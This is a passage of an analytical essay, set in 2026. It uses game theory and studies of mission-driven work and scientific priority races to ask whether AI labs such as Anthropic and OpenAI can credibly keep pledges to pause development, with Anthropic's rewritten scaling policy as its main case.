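Gerstner's support is weak evidence that investors would accept a long pause, because nobody had asked them to. Hindustan Times judged that none of Amodei's proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic's business, since its existing models were good enough for most business customers. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the large share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from models less than six months old, but investors who believed it had little reason to object to the proposals.

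OpenAI's postponed listing looks like better evidence for the theory. In an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman told *Fortune* that the company would not go public in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company. In the example, staying private would keep the investors' limit at 8 weeks instead of 5. However, OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready to list until 2027, so Altman may have given up very little. The decision also left him dependent on private investors, who can have limits of their own.

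EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that the leaders may also have self-interested reasons to support a slowdown. It might delay stricter laws, hold back smaller competitors and give the biggest labs time to earn back what they had spent. Such motives could make a pledge easier to ratify, because investors who wouldn't give up profit for safety might still accept a pause that protected their profits. They would probably also want to end the pause as soon as it no longer protected those profits.

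### What the leaders could do alone

Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, then labs and democratic governments would regulate the pace of AI together, and finally the United States would seek agreement with China.

Anthropic could take the first step without anyone else's permission, and Amodei committed to it immediately. Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). By mid-October, Anthropic had given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to what its employees have, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

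An evaluator reassures rivals only if they trust it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* complains that METR has had funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. A rival might reasonably wonder how frank an evaluator will be with a client that can replace it.

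The second step depended on other labs and on the US government. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver of competition law so that labs could discuss joint limits, but lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies worried that it would strengthen the biggest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The legal risk remained on 3 November, when Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

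The third step depended on governments, which showed little interest in slowing down. Four days before the essay, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. Trump responded to the essay by saying "Whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

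Amodei thought democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In the example, a five-week lead would rule out a six-week pause even if everyone in both labs wanted one.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. His test is too simple, because a refusal wouldn't prove that Amodei or Altman was lying. A lab in a stag hunt may refuse to slow down alone only because it doesn't trust its rival to do the same.

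Still, Sacks was right that leaders can use constraints as an excuse. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Altman approved of those efforts or had not yet got the company's lobbyists to follow his own view.

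In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Acting alone, Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. This rough comparison fits Putnam's theory, since a lab's investors and staff should tolerate a longer wait if competitors have to wait too. But Anthropic may also have chosen a short period because it is testing a new procedure. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

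### How a lab differs from a government

Putnam's theory was about governments, and labs differ from them in having no ratification vote. His definition of ratification covers informal acceptance, so engineers who refuse to stop a training run, or suppliers who refuse to relax a contract, can still defeat a pledge. But without a vote, an analyst may not discover the limits of a lab's win-set until somebody crosses them. The theory can predict whether a lab will keep a pledge only if the analyst estimates those limits beforehand, for instance from contracts, cash reserves and what investors say, rather than inferring them from which pledges the lab kept.

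A lab's leaders also choose many of the people who must agree. Carter had to deal with the senators voters elected, whereas a chief executive can hire cautious researchers, promote them or let them leave. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and will move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. Such changes could make a pause easier to keep. A chief executive who wanted to escape a pledge could make the opposite changes and then say that the staff would not accept it. Leaders have less choice over investors once the public can buy shares.

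Pledges are easier to rewrite than treaties. In Putnam's account, one side can't change an agreement without the other's consent. When a lab makes a pledge on its own, no other side has to consent, so the lab can revise the wording before doing something the old wording would have forbidden. A lab that revises its policy as often as Anthropic did in 2026 could keep every pledge on its website while doing things it once promised not to do. To test prediction 6, an observer has to compare the lab's conduct with the wording its rivals relied on.

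Labs may be better placed than governments to judge what their counterparts would accept. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries. Lab staff move between companies, as Coxon did, and some investors own shares in several labs. These people can tell one lab what another would accept, and they can press for the same policy in two labs at once.

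### When sincere leaders still race

Prediction 6 needs to also require that the pledge stay acceptable, for its whole duration, to everyone who could end it. This makes long pledges harder to trust than short ones. Suppose a lab's leaders are completely sincere about a pledge, but each month there is a 5% chance that investors, staff or suppliers will force them to abandon it. The pledge then has about a 77% chance of lasting five months and a 74% chance of lasting six. A rival that needs to be at least 75% confident that the pledge will last, as in the worked example, would join a five-month pause but not a six-month one.

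Prediction 2, that high enough shared risk makes a mutual pause self-sustaining, can still hold if labs may defect involuntarily, but the risk has to be higher. Suppose each lab has only a 70% chance of carrying out a pause that its leader orders, and races if it fails. The lowest chance of disaster at which a mutual pause is an equilibrium then rises from about 7.7% to about 10.6%. At 10%, each leader could want a mutual pause, know that the other wants one too, and still race, because neither is confident enough that the other's organisation would carry it out.

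Outside evaluators can only partly solve this problem. They can tell a rival that a training run has stopped, but not whether the lab's investors will tolerate another month without it. Before the pause begins, the lab could give its rival some assurance by having its board approve a fixed length for the pause and getting its suppliers to agree to lower charges. This assurance matters most when the danger is moderate. If the chance of disaster were below 7.7%, no assurance would be enough. At 20%, the required trust would be only 33%, and a rival could pause alongside a lab with serious internal divisions.

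## Does a safety mission make a pause pledge easier to keep?

A mission is a stated purpose other than profit that members of an organisation value for its own sake. Anthropic and OpenAI both have one, roughly to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. If a lab's investors and staff shared that purpose, fewer of them would object to a pause, and its leaders could promise a longer one. But people who want AI to turn out well may also believe it will turn out better if their own lab develops advanced AI first.

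### What a mission is worth to an employer

The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled mission-driven work in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that her project succeeds. She dislikes that effort as much as losing e²/2 in pay. Success is worth π to her employer and brings her a bonus b, plus a satisfaction θ if she shares the employer's mission. She does best by choosing an effort of b + θ. The employer does best by offering a bonus of (π − θ)/2, or none if θ is larger than π, unless she has a much better job to go to.

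Suppose π is 0.8. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. One who values success at 0.4 for its own sake gets a bonus of 0.2 but succeeds 60% of the time. After paying the bonus, the employer gains an average of 0.36 from the second worker, compared with 0.16 from the first.

Sorting matters for the same reason. If two employers have different missions and each has hired the worker who believes in the other's, each project succeeds 40% of the time. If the workers swap jobs, each project's success rate rises to 60%, so output rises by half although nobody has become more skilled.

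A shared mission could also reduce how much effort a lab loses during a pause. Suppose a lab stops commercial work for six months and moves its staff to safety research, which earns no bonus. In the model, a worker who cares only about money stops trying, while one who values the research at 0.4 still makes an effort of 0.4. This works only if she cares about safety in particular. A researcher who joined to build an AI that cures diseases may see a pause as a betrayal of the mission.

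Besley and Ghatak warned that matching workers to organizations whose missions they share can entrench resistance to change. Staff might resist a new chief executive who wanted to drop a pause pledge if they had joined because of it, or one who wanted to introduce a pledge if they had joined to build AI.

Scott Stern found evidence that some workers accept lower pay to do the kind of work they want. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he surveyed biologists who had received several job offers and compared the offers made to the same person. Comparing offers made to different people would have hidden any trade-off between freedom and pay, because the best scientists tend to get more of both. Employers who let scientists publish their research offered roughly 20% to 25% less.

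Wanting to publish is different from caring about safety, and publishing also helps a scientist's career. But suppose that 200 researchers each accept $750,000 a year from a lab with a pause pledge when they could earn $1 million at a lab without one. If the lab dropped its pledge, it would have to pay them $50 million more a year in total to keep them, which would be less than 0.1% of revenue for Anthropic. Staff who care about a pledge therefore can't make it expensive to break just by asking for higher pay, though they could do more damage by leaving.

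### Would non-profit status help?

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001) explains why even a founder who wants to be rich might set up a non-profit. Customers often pay before they can judge quality, and a founder who already has their money can gain by cutting quality. Customers who expect this will pay less.

Suppose removing a safeguard would save $100 million, and the harm to customers would trouble the founder as much as losing $60 million. If she owned an ordinary company, she would remove the safeguard and keep the savings. A non-profit can't distribute profits to her, so she could enjoy the savings only as perks, such as a grander office. If a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to her, the savings are worth only $50 million to her, and she would leave the safeguard in place.

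None of the leading labs fits this example well. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which can pay out profits. Even in a pure non-profit, the perk a researcher wants most might be more computing power to train a bigger model. If a dollar of computing power is worth 90 cents to the founder, removing the safeguard is worth $90 million to her, so she removes it. Non-profit status weakens the temptation to race for money but does little to deter people who race because they want to build the technology.

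### Caring more about the outcome can help or hurt

In the worked example, a safety mission could change several payoffs at once. People who care about humanity might consider disaster worse than an ordinary company would, which raises D. They might also dread a victory by a careless or power-hungry rival, which raises L. And they might think their own victory would do the world a lot of good, which raises W.

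| The lab's view | W | L | D | Mutual pause is an equilibrium if q is at least | Required trust at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 1 | 12 | 7.7% | 75% |
| Disaster is worse | 1 | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 45% |
| The rival's victory is worse | 1 | 3 | 12 | 7.7% | 86% |
| Both are worse | 1 | 3 | 20 | 4.8% | 62% |
| Both are worse, and its own victory is better | 2 | 3 | 20 | 9.1% | 92% |

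Fear of the rival raises the required trust but, as before, doesn't change the threshold for a mutual pause. If the lab also considers disaster worse, it still needs less trust than in the original example. With D at 20, the required trust would rise above 75% again only if L exceeded about 6.3.

A lab's belief in its own virtue weakens a pause pledge more. The lab in the last row considers disaster much worse than the original lab does, yet it must be 92% sure that its rival will pause before it will pause itself. If D were still 12 and W were 2, it would race even against a rival that was certain to pause. So a forecaster who hears a chief executive call AI terribly dangerous can't conclude that he will pause without also knowing what he thinks of his rivals and of himself.

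### "Better us than them"

Labs with a safety mission often justify racing by saying that somebody will build powerful AI, so it had better be them. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody will soon build very powerful AI whether or not this lab pauses.
2. The labs that would lead in its absence are less careful.
3. A lab at the frontier can reduce the danger in ways that a lab behind it can't.
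4. This benefit outweighs the danger that the lab adds by racing.
5. The lab will stay more careful than its rivals while it competes with them.

Anthropic relied on a version of the argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet.

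The first premise can be partly self-fulfilling. If every lab believes that the others will race whatever happens, they all race, even in a stag hunt. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that endorsing this logic makes other people less willing to accept the sacrifices that restraint requires. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any lone pause as an opportunity. If he is right about even one capable company, the premise is hard to reject, but he chose not to name any, so outsiders can't easily check his claim.

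Every lab can believe the second premise about the others. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI. If two labs each set L at 3 because each thinks the other is less careful, both need 86% trust, though at most one can be right. But labs do differ, and outsiders can sometimes see how. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that no leading AI company except Anthropic explains in a structured way why it goes ahead with its models, including those it uses only internally.

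There is good evidence for the third premise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Rivals might have ignored a company that was far behind. But Anthropic got this influence by publishing a policy that contained a pause pledge, so the episode is at least as good an argument for making pledges as for racing.

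The fourth premise depends on the size of the risks. Suppose a careful lab's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 20% chance. If the rival races alone, the risk is 20%. If both race and are equally likely to win, the average risk is 15%, so the careful lab makes the world safer by taking part. But competition may lead both to cut corners. If this adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk from each lab, the careful lab makes disaster more likely by racing.

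With the original payoffs, the careful lab would still prefer racing until competition added about 12 points, because it also wants to win and avoid losing. If the true figure were between 5 and 12, the lab would increase the danger by racing while claiming, perhaps sincerely, that its decision helped safety.

The fifth premise depends on how well a lab keeps to its safety mission under pressure, and Anthropic's changes to its pause pledge are the best-documented test of this.

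### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. The policy required any model that reached a given level of dangerous capability to have matching safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted by thezvi). The policy described the safeguards for the next levels in detail and left those for more distant levels largely undefined.

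According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened this exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, one of the danger levels without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

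In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third of its safety levels, which included filters to stop people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. The work required many departments with different priorities to cooperate, and the policy made it clear to all of them that the company had publicly committed to the goal.

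Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause |
| Rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic isn't bound by its recommendations for the industry |
| Theft by powerful states | Future models will need protection against it | A recommendation for the whole industry |
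| Existing protections against weapons misuse | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months |

Two conditional promises to delay remained. One applies when Anthropic has a significant lead. The other applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. Anthropic would then delay its own work until it matched their standard. The second promise resembles the behavior of a cautious player in a stag hunt, but its condition is demanding. If each of three competitors independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all three did would be only 73%.

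The default also changed. Anthropic previously began with strict requirements and could relax them if a rival was careless. Under the new policy, it begins with looser requirements and tightens them if its rivals are careful or far behind. Labs know little about each other's safeguards, so the default will often stay in place.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests had turned out too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger level. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A report by the research institute RAND had found that the highest standard of protection against theft was "currently not possible".

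Biological risk is an example of what Anthropic meant by ambiguity. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, and even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training, Futurism reported. He saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

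Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, and says that a voluntary pause was never one of their core goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to improve their safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He had been pressing for the change for about a year. He denies that a sudden increase in danger or new pessimism about regulation prompted it, and thinks the old policy had design flaws.

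Karnofsky's main complaint was about incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anyone who declared that a model had reached one of these levels would therefore have done the company enormous damage. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that the models hadn't reached them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

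A pledge has a serious weakness if the lab judges for itself whether the trigger has been met, because the more the lab would lose by pausing, the more reason it has not to find the evidence that would require a pause. An outside body could judge instead, though Anthropic says that no well-established organisations for reviewing its risk reports exist yet.

Karnofsky also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race, because some rivals would see a pause as an opportunity. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would take that opportunity too, so his objection makes sense only if he thinks those rivals wouldn't want a mutual pause either. In that case, Anthropic's own payoffs hardly matter, because a lab that needs only a 45% chance of its rival pausing still races if it thinks that chance is near zero.

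### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but he holds the company responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Some employees had encouraged that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast, according to thezvi. Those conversations were private and he gives only one side of them, so a public exchange is better evidence. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

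Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded more, writing that much of the first version's text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement, including his own. He also said that staff had been able to read early discussions of something like the new policy since January 2025, more than a year before the public heard about it.

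thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still considers it a broken promise on which people had relied, and expects it to make future agreements between labs harder. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should answer for it even when breaking them is sensible.

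Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They also see a drawback, because a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Karnofsky thinks most people would have seen it as a false alarm.

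The dispute is partly about what "commitment" means, but the answer could affect whether rivals pause. A rival that read the 2023 text as a firm promise might have put the chance of an Anthropic pause at 90%, but it might have said 50% if it had known that the company could rewrite the promise whenever its leaders thought best. At a 10% chance of disaster, the rival would have paused only if it had made the higher estimate.

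### Learning or drifting?

Mission drift is a gradual change in what an organisation does while its stated purpose stays the same. thezvi sees the rewritten policy as the second instance at Anthropic. In the first, employees told several people outside the company around 2022 that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and some of those people based career decisions on this. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were at the frontier. thezvi accepts that the company may never have strictly promised not to push the frontier forward, and most of the evidence is private.

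The timing of some changes also looks like drift. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated its third safety level, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that level's security standard had to cover. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a level close to automating an entry-level researcher's work, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0 removed that level two weeks later. But Anthropic had a reason for each change, and it had already published a sabotage risk report for its newest model that was close to what the abandoned rule would have required.

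Later revisions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit. Under the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no specific promise applies. But the July revision also ended the requirement that all staff with regular clearance receive completely unredacted risk reports. Now at least 200 people must receive them, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. Two hundred people was under 4% of Anthropic's workforce at the end of September. Anthropic gave secrecy and rapid growth as its reasons, but the change leaves fewer insiders able to notice if the company plays down a danger.

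Growth can cause drift even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a lab's first 200 employees set D at 20, and it then hires 800 people who set D at 8. The average falls to 10.4. If the lab's decisions reflect that average, its required trust rises from 45% to 87%. The risk is greatest when the lab's shares become valuable, because the jobs then attract people who would want them even without the mission.

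Chris Painter of METR told *Time* he worried that, without fixed levels that force a halt, danger might rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Karnofsky would answer that the fixed levels had never marked such a moment clearly.

Anthropic delayed training a model for a month while it improved its security, which is some evidence that a mission can still influence a company after it drops a rule. The evidence is weak because a company that cared only about profit would also want to protect its most valuable product from theft. In April, thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly harmed its own interests by doing so. It is debatable whether a month is long enough.

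### Does a shared mission turn a lab into one player?

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a well-matched worker wants much of what her employer wants. A lab of such workers should be easier to treat as a single player than one in which staff want money, investors want growth and only the founders care about safety. The policy rewrite gives this view some support. Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, and several employees defended it in public.

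People who were unanimous at the end may have disagreed at the start. Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year. Thomas considers the new policy an improvement but described something like mourning for the spirit of the first one.

Employees who share a safety mission can also disagree about whether to pause. For example, two employees might both set D at 20. One has the other payoffs of the original example and needs 45% trust that the rival will pause. The other holds the views in the last row of the first table and needs 92%. If both think the rival is 70% likely to pause, the first will want to pause and the second will want to race, and each will say that safety requires their choice. An analyst who knew only that they shared a mission would expect them to agree. Anthropic exists because people who had shared OpenAI's mission could not agree on how to pursue it.

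Prediction 1, that a lab drops an unenforced pledge once keeping it would hurt the lab more than dropping it, fits the rewriting well. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the pledge, and the company removed it when it might soon have required a long pause. The safety mission didn't prevent this, and was even part of the justification. A company interested only in profit might have done the same at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which motive was decisive.

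A mission can still make a pledge last longer, because a lab that attracted staff and supporters with a promise loses more by breaking it. In the original example, if lost goodwill lowers the lab's payoff from breaking its pledge by a further 0.25, the lab keeps the pledge as long as it thinks the rival is at least 54% likely to pause, instead of 75%. Anthropic kept its general promise for 29 months, but there is no sign that the promise ever required a pause that would have hurt the company.

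The evidence is more mixed on prediction 5, that labs with the same external incentives behave alike whoever runs them. In 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its own safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Karnofsky doesn't believe that a policy like Anthropic's will make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. Labs with different missions and owners had therefore come to similar positions on the most expensive step, slowing down alone.

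The labs differed more on commitments that were easier to keep. Anthropic was the first to publish a scaling policy, and it went further than its rivals in explaining the risks of its unreleased models. A forecaster could reasonably use a lab's mission to predict how much it will disclose and how hard it will work on safeguards that don't slow it down. The forecaster would do better to look at the lab's rivals when predicting whether it will stop while they continue.

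## How does the wish to be first affect restraint?

A person who wants to be first has a reason to race even against a rival he trusts completely, because the rival would get the credit for succeeding. If he only wants AI to benefit humanity, he should be content for any careful lab to build it.

### Four rewards for being first

A lab's leaders and researchers can gain four things by being first, and people often confuse them. One is profit, since a lab that releases a much better model can win customers before its rivals catch up. Another is scientific priority, which is recognition for achieving something first, such as inventing a new training method. The other two are standing among peers, meaning how others in the field rank a person or lab, and a place in history.

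Rivals can share profit, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms earn more if they advance together, but two labs can't each rank above the other. A scientist who is first to a discovery keeps that priority permanently, whereas a lab can lose its standing when a competitor releases a better model. A place in history differs from both because people can earn one by refusing to do something, and because it is worth nothing if nobody survives to remember them.

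### Why science rewards the first finder

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists give up their discoveries by publishing them, since anyone may then use them. The only property they keep is recognition for having made the discovery. Merton thought this explained why even modest scientists fought over who had made a discovery first, and why bystanders with nothing to gain took sides.

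In *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explain why science rewards being first. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) restates much of their explanation. Funders can't see how hard a scientist works, so if they paid for effort, a lazy scientist could claim to have worked hard and failed. They can, however, check a published result. Discovering something a second time adds nothing to what people know, and the runner-up can't easily prove that he didn't copy the winner. The scientific community therefore gives roughly the whole reward to whoever publishes first, and universities pay salaries for teaching so that the losers can still make a living.

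The wish to be first encourages scientists to hurry, but it also makes them share their findings, because they must publish to claim priority. Companies more often keep their discoveries secret and profit from them. AI labs can do some of both by announcing that a model has solved a famous problem without explaining how they trained it. This brings them much of the fame of a discovery while protecting the commercial secret. Labs then still have a reason to rush, but the public doesn't get the openness that normally comes with claiming priority.

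### What second place costs

Many economic models assume that the loser of a scientific race gets nothing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this in structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the public Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a team deposited the same protein as a competitor, or a very similar one, before the competitor's version became public.

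Both teams had finished their work, so any later difference between them came mostly from the order in which they published. The papers published second received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Much of the gap in citations came from which journals published the papers. Among papers in the same journal, those published second had only 4% fewer citations.

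Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a competitor was to beat them between submission and publication. The biologists put the chance at 27%, while the rate in the database was 3%. They thought they would lose 59% of their citations if beaten, compared with 21% in the database. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations, roughly 25 times the 0.6% that the database implies.

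If lab leaders overestimated the harm from losing as much as the biologists overestimated the citation penalty, they would act as if L were about 2.8 instead of 1. In the worked example with a 10% chance of disaster, the required trust would rise from 75% to 85%. Better information about what happens to labs that come second might therefore make a pause easier. But the leaders may have more reason for fear than the biologists, because a lab that falls behind can lose customers and investors as well as credit.

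### What haste does to the work

In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examined whether competition to be first makes scientists less careful. They estimated how promising each protein had looked at the start from information already available, such as the number of papers others had written about it. The database also includes objective measures of each structure's quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could detect.

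In one study, projects at the 90th percentile of promise were 60% more likely to involve a race than projects at the 10th. Researchers finished the more promising projects more than two months faster, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might simply be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein used a comparison group of publicly funded teams whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. These teams published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other researchers, so they had less reason to worry about being first. Relative to the pattern in these teams, competition made researchers finish the most promising projects over four months faster and lowered the quality of the resulting structures by 0.4 standard deviations. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers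 who believed a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

This is good evidence that competition for credit can reduce care even when nobody is selling the result. It doesn't completely separate the desire for fame from the desire for money, because credit also helps scientists win grants and promotions. In structural biology, later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment at a cost of about $120,000. A lab that rushed its safety tests on a dangerous model might not get a second attempt.

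### Fame in the worked example

If fame doubles the value of winning, W rises from 1 to 2, while L stays at 1 and D at 12. At a 10% chance of disaster, a lab that races alone then gets 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.6, instead of −0.3. That is more than the 0 it gets from a mutual pause, so a mutual pause is no longer an equilibrium. For a mutual pause to be an equilibrium, the chance of disaster would now have to be at least 14.3%, up from 7.7%.

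Labs can also gain reputation by showing restraint. If each lab gained more than 0.6 in reputation from a joint pause, mutual pause would again be an equilibrium at 10%. The table uses a gain of 0.8.

| What brings fame | Both pause | It races, the rival pauses | Mutual pause is an equilibrium if q is at least | Required trust at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original example) | 0 | −0.30 | 7.7% | 75% |
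| Winning | 0 | 0.60 | 14.3% | No level is enough |
| Winning, or pausing together | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8.6% | 87% |
| Winning, or pausing even if the rival races | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8.6% | 73% |

If people admire a lab only for taking part in a joint pause, the lab must be 87% sure that its rival will pause before it will pause itself. That threshold drops to 73% if people would admire the lab just as much for pausing alone, because it would then get some reward even if the rival races.

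Restraint probably brings less fame than winning does, because people can see a new model but not a disaster that a pause prevented. A lab that pauses may also look as if it has fallen behind for ordinary reasons, unless outsiders can confirm that it had something to hold back.

### Why rank is harder to share than money

In a hypothetical race, two labs care only about their rank. Being ahead is worth 0.5 to a lab and being behind is worth −0.5. If they keep racing, the leader has a 70% chance of finishing ahead, so its expected payoff is 0.2 and the follower's is −0.2.

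A permanent pause that froze the labs' positions would give the leader 0.5 and the follower −0.5, so compared with racing, the leader would gain 0.3 and the follower would lose 0.3. A pause that let the follower draw level would give both labs 0, so the leader would lose 0.2 and the follower would gain 0.2. No pause can improve both labs' standing. They might still agree to pause because of the danger, but they would have reason to argue about the terms.

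If two labs were arguing about money, one could pay the other, but first place is much harder to divide. A leading lab that wants to be first may therefore accept a pause that preserves its lead, even if it would refuse one that let its rival catch up. The rival, however, would have more reason to refuse a pause that kept it behind.

Credit for discoveries is easier to share than rank, as the 44% that went to the losing papers suggests. Some journals now offer a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a rival has published the same result first. Labs could protect credit in a similar way during a pause in releases by giving an outside body sealed, dated records of their results. A lab that held back a model could later prove that it had reached a result first. This would protect its scientific priority but not its revenue, and it wouldn't help during a pause in training,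 when there would be no new results to record.

### What lab founders have said about being first

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI later that year. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a 2016 email, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

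Both emails are about the danger of a rival winning, which affects L rather than W in the worked example. They give less evidence about whether either man wanted fame.

A message from September 2017 has more to do with personal standing. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders of OpenAI, told Altman they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They also told Musk they were worried he might end up with absolute control over AGI. These emails are more candid than interviews, but they are selective, because Musk and OpenAI each published messages that supported their own side of the dispute.

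Some of the rivalries between labs are also personal. According to TIME, a person who spoke to Dario Amodei in 2020, the year he left OpenAI, said Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. Amodei's doctoral supervisor, Michael Berry, told Big Technology he imagined that people had always applauded Amodei's achievements until he reached Princeton, where that mostly stopped. Berry thought Amodei was "kind of a proud person", but also said he valued teamwork in a system designed to recognise individuals, so Berry's recollections don't clearly show that Amodei wanted all the credit.

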